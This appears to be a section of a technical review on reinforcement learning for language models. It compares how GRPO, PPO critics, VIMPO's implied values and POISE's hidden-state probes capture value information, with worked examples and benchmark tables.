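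Take the earlier group of eight responses, five of them correct, in which correct responses score +0.77 and wrong ones −1.29. Suppose four of the eight share their first step, and only one of those four is correct. The shared tokens have the same probability in all four responses, so the update depends only on their total score:

0.77 − 3 × 1.29 = −3.10, or −0.77 per response

GRPO would make the same update if it gave the shared step a reward of 0.25, since (0.25 − 0.625)/0.484 = −0.77. This reward is the fraction of the four sampled continuations from that step that succeeded, so it is a rollout estimate of the step's value. The update makes the shared step less likely even though one of the responses containing it was correct.

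The proof assumes that the loss weights all tokens in the group equally and that the policy is updated once per batch, so clipping has no effect. How much text the responses share also matters. When Sullivan and Koller tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses had no overlap, and the proportion of tokens in common prefixes rose sharply as validation reward levelled off. But a single shared token counts as overlap. If two responses have a 0.95 probability of continuing to match at each token, they share only 19 tokens on average, while responses in this experiment could be up to 4,096 tokens long.

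Implicit step rewards can have large effects. In a toy task, a small GPT-2 model made four left-or-right choices. The best path earned 1, every other path with the same first choice earned −1, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. In the last 50 training steps, the model trained with GRPO never produced the best path. Training had made the model avoid that path's first choice because most paths that began with it earned −1. A modified version of GRPO, which divides each shared token's loss by the number of responses that share it, produced the best path 75 percent of the time.

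This kind of credit isn't specific to GRPO. Even with one response per prompt, a token's average score over many updates reflects the value after it, as the formula in the previous section shows. PPO with λ = 1 has the same property. The proof regroups terms already in the loss, so it shows how outcomes affect the probabilities of individual steps, but not that the network stores each step's value where a probe could find it.

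### Values implied by token probabilities

Another argument is that a good enough policy must contain value information, because its token probabilities depend on it. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VIMPO*, turn this into a training method. They assume that at every prefix the policy maximises the expected value after the next token, minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between the two models' token probabilities. The best policy under this trade-off is

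π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( V(sa)/β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and subtracting the average over next tokens removes Z(s):

β · [ log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) − KL(s) ] = V(sa) − V(s)

The right side is the change in value across the token, so comparing the two models' probabilities would give this change for every token without a critic.

In the three-branch example, the policy takes the key step, the neutral step and the error with probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent. With β = 0.5, the relation holds if the reference model's probabilities are about 12, 41 and 47 percent. For the key step, the log-ratio is 0.90 and the KL divergence is 0.20, so the implied change is 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, which matches the actual change.

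These implied changes always pass the one-step consistency check because the KL divergence is the average log-ratio, which makes the changes average to zero over the possible next tokens for any two models. The implied values would still form a martingale if tuning made the policy worse, so only a comparison with outcomes can show whether they are right. Kang and colleagues build that comparison into training by penalising the squared difference between a response's reward minus the group average and the sum of the implied changes along the response.

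The assumptions are demanding, because training usually stops before the policy reaches the optimum and many GRPO runs use no KL penalty. The relation can also be impossible to satisfy when β is small. Kang and colleagues use β = 0.0005. On a problem with an average reward of 0.6, the implied changes in value over a correct response must add up to 0.4, which requires a total log-ratio of at least 800. But this total can't exceed the negative log-probability of the response under the reference model. For a 1,000-token response with an average negative log-probability of 0.3 per token, that limit is 300. VIMPO was more accurate than GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks, but it could be more accurate even if the implied values were wrong.

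Xu and colleagues used a related identity to motivate their search for value neurons, but one of their experiments casts doubt on log-ratios as a practical source of values. In the search experiment described earlier, choosing steps by the log-ratio between a tuned model and its base gave an average accuracy of 63.5 percent. Choosing at random gave 66.1 percent, and the change probe gave 72.3 percent. Hidden states were therefore more useful than token probabilities for ranking steps in this experiment, although the log-ratio scores left out the KL correction, which may have lowered their accuracy.

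Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, look for value information in the backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each hidden state during training. They show that if text generation were differentiable and its randomness took the form of added noise, the average backward signal would equal the gradient of the value, the direction in which changing a hidden state would raise the expected reward fastest. Real token sampling isn't differentiable, but they argue that attention provides another route for the signal and that the remaining error is small when the policy is nearly certain of each token.

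Asadulaev and colleagues define the route through attention between final-layer states, which needs correcting because later tokens in a standard transformer attend only to states below the final layer. A larger limitation for this comparison is that the backward signal exists only during training, after the reward is known. A probe reads the forward pass, and the gradient of the value at a state doesn't determine the value itself.

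### A probe in place of a critic

The best evidence that a policy's hidden states can partly replace a critic comes from POISE, the method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, which fits a probe during reinforcement learning. The policy's loss has the same form as GRPO's, with one score shared by every token in a response, but the baseline comes from the probe instead of the group average.

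The policy generates two responses to each prompt. A linear probe uses hidden states from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning in one response, along with the average uncertainty about the next token, to predict the reward of the other response. This prediction serves as the other response's baseline. Predicting a response's baseline from that same response would bias the update, and doing so lowered the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 50.1 to 40.7 percent.

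Before using the probe in training, the researchers compared it with a critic as large as the policy, across four models and five datasets. The probe had a lower mean absolute error in 16 of the 20 combinations and correlated more strongly with measured success rates in 18. On mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, the correlation was 0.87 for the probe and 0.68 for the critic.

The comparison favoured the probe in two ways. The critic read only the prompt, while the probe also read a complete response, which reveals a lot about how the model copes with the problem. A separate experiment on Qwen3-4B shows how much this matters:

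| Probe input | Correlation with success rate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.49 | 0.251 |
| Hidden states at the end of the prompt | 0.57 | 0.234 |
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.78 | 0.152 |
| Hidden states at the end of the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.132 |
| Both sets of hidden states and uncertainty | 0.83 | 0.124 |

With only the prompt as input, the probe's correlation was below the critic's 0.68, although its error was slightly lower. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, since the full probe scored 0.87 in one and 0.83 in the other, but most of its lead in correlation seems to come from having a response as input.

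The small training set also favored the probe. Both predictors trained on 4,096 examples, which is enough for a linear probe but may be too few for a whole network. The critic learned almost nothing on one coding dataset, where its correlation was only 0.06.

POISE also did slightly better than PPO with a token-by-token critic in full training runs. On Qwen3-4B, POISE averaged 58.1 percent over 17 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for PPO. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the averages were 49.9 and 49.3. PPO was better in some areas, including mathematics and code on Qwen3-4B. PPO used λ = 1, so both methods subtracted a baseline from the final reward. POISE uses one baseline for the whole response, while the critic's can change at every token. The similar scores suggest that changing the baseline within a response added little, which fits the earlier finding that critics mostly predict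 a problem's average.

The probe stayed about equally accurate as the policy changed, but the researchers refitted it at every step, so this doesn't show that training created the information. Some of it was present without reinforcement learning. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models learned to reason by imitating another model's responses, and the probe's correlation on the 1.5-billion-parameter version was 0.83 on the same mathematics dataset. All of these results use one value per prompt, so they don't show whether a probe can track changes in value within a response.

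### Value coordinates before and after tuning

Xu and colleagues come closest to comparing the hidden states of models tuned by different algorithms. They trained value probes on the base model Qwen-2.5-7B and two tuned versions of it, PPO-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, then checked whether the probes relied on the same coordinates. PPO-Zero's name indicates that it was tuned with PPO. SimpleRL-Zoo is usually described as tuned with GRPO, but Xu and colleagues don't name its algorithm. They also note that the training pipelines differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of algorithm.

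They measured overlap as the number of shared coordinates divided by the number in either set. Converting this to the share of each model's top coordinates that also appear in the other's gives approximately:

| Coordinates compared | By chance | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 50% | 84% | 83% | 81% |
| Top 10% | 10% | 60% | 58% | 53% |
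| Top 1% | 1% | 44% | 45% | 38% |

Each tuned model has more in common with the base model than with the other tuned model. We would expect this if both had inherited most of their value coordinates from pretraining and then changed separately. The PPO-tuned model had moved no further from the base model than the GRPO-tuned model had.

It isn't clear how much, if at all, tuning changed the coordinates, because two probes trained on the same model with different responses might also share only 44 percent of their top coordinates. Without a comparison between two such probes, the 56 percent that differ could be noise from fitting. The overlap could also have a cause unrelated to value, such as a few coordinates with unusually large activations in all three models. Identical starting weights are a less likely cause. The next-token probe from the ablation experiments shared only 0.7 percent of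 the value probe's top coordinates, against 0.5 percent expected by chance.

Even a perfect overlap would show only that the probes use the same coordinates. Those coordinates could still predict success much better in one model than in the other, and these measurements don't test whether either model's predictions satisfy the Bellman relation.

### When PPO or GRPO gives the better policy

Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that which algorithm produces the better model depends mainly on batch size, task difficulty and how heavily PPO relies on its critic.

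| Task | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | best PPO version ahead by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 and 16 responses | GRPO ahead or tied at 1,024 and 4,096 responses |
| Computer tasks in a terminal, Qwen3.5-4B | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses | tied at 2,048 responses |

Using a critic saved computation when batches were small. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation. The terminal-task results come from one training run per setting.

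To explain the pattern, Wei and colleagues measure how closely each update points in the direction that would raise expected reward fastest. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine between the two directions is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the cosine for an average over infinitely many responses, and ν measures the noise from individual responses. A critic can lower ν, but relying on its intermediate predictions can also lower c. Larger batches reduce the effect of this noise but can't raise the cosine above c.

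Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 1,000 responses per batch, the cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 16,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.89 for GRPO. The critic is equally accurate at both batch sizes, but PPO gives the better update only with the smaller batch. We therefore can't rank the policies' value signals by ranking the trained policies.

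A critic can also help by predicting only each problem's average reward, without tracking anything within a response. This would still reduce noise, particularly when the batch is too small for GRPO to estimate that average well. In simulated control tasks, setting λ = 1, which removes PPO's reliance on intermediate predictions, changed scores by at most 0.004 compared with the version that relied on them least. GRPO's policy can improve without any internal value signal, because its loss requires only final rewards.

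### What the indirect evidence supports

These comparisons cover prompt values, shared coordinates and the quality of trained policies. None of them measures the Bellman error of both a PPO value head and a probe on a GRPO-tuned model, so they can't show which is more consistent.

The evidence favours the explanation that models have much of the information about a prompt's value before reinforcement learning. The probe results on imitation-trained models support this directly, and the overlap with the base model is consistent with it. There is no comparable evidence about how value changes within a response. GRPO training could still make hidden states respond more strongly to errors and key steps, and neither the overlap scores nor POISE's prompt-level predictions would show this.

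Comparing a value head with a probe needs the least new work. Wang and colleagues have already trained several critics on one frozen policy and compared the changes in value that the critics predict with changes estimated from 128 continuations per anchor. Fitting a probe to that policy's hidden states with the same labels, and scoring it on the same responses, would show whether the policy contains information that the critics don't capture. Because the anchors are set at fractions of each response's length, this would test tracking but not drift. A drift test would need predictions at other positions, but no new continuations.
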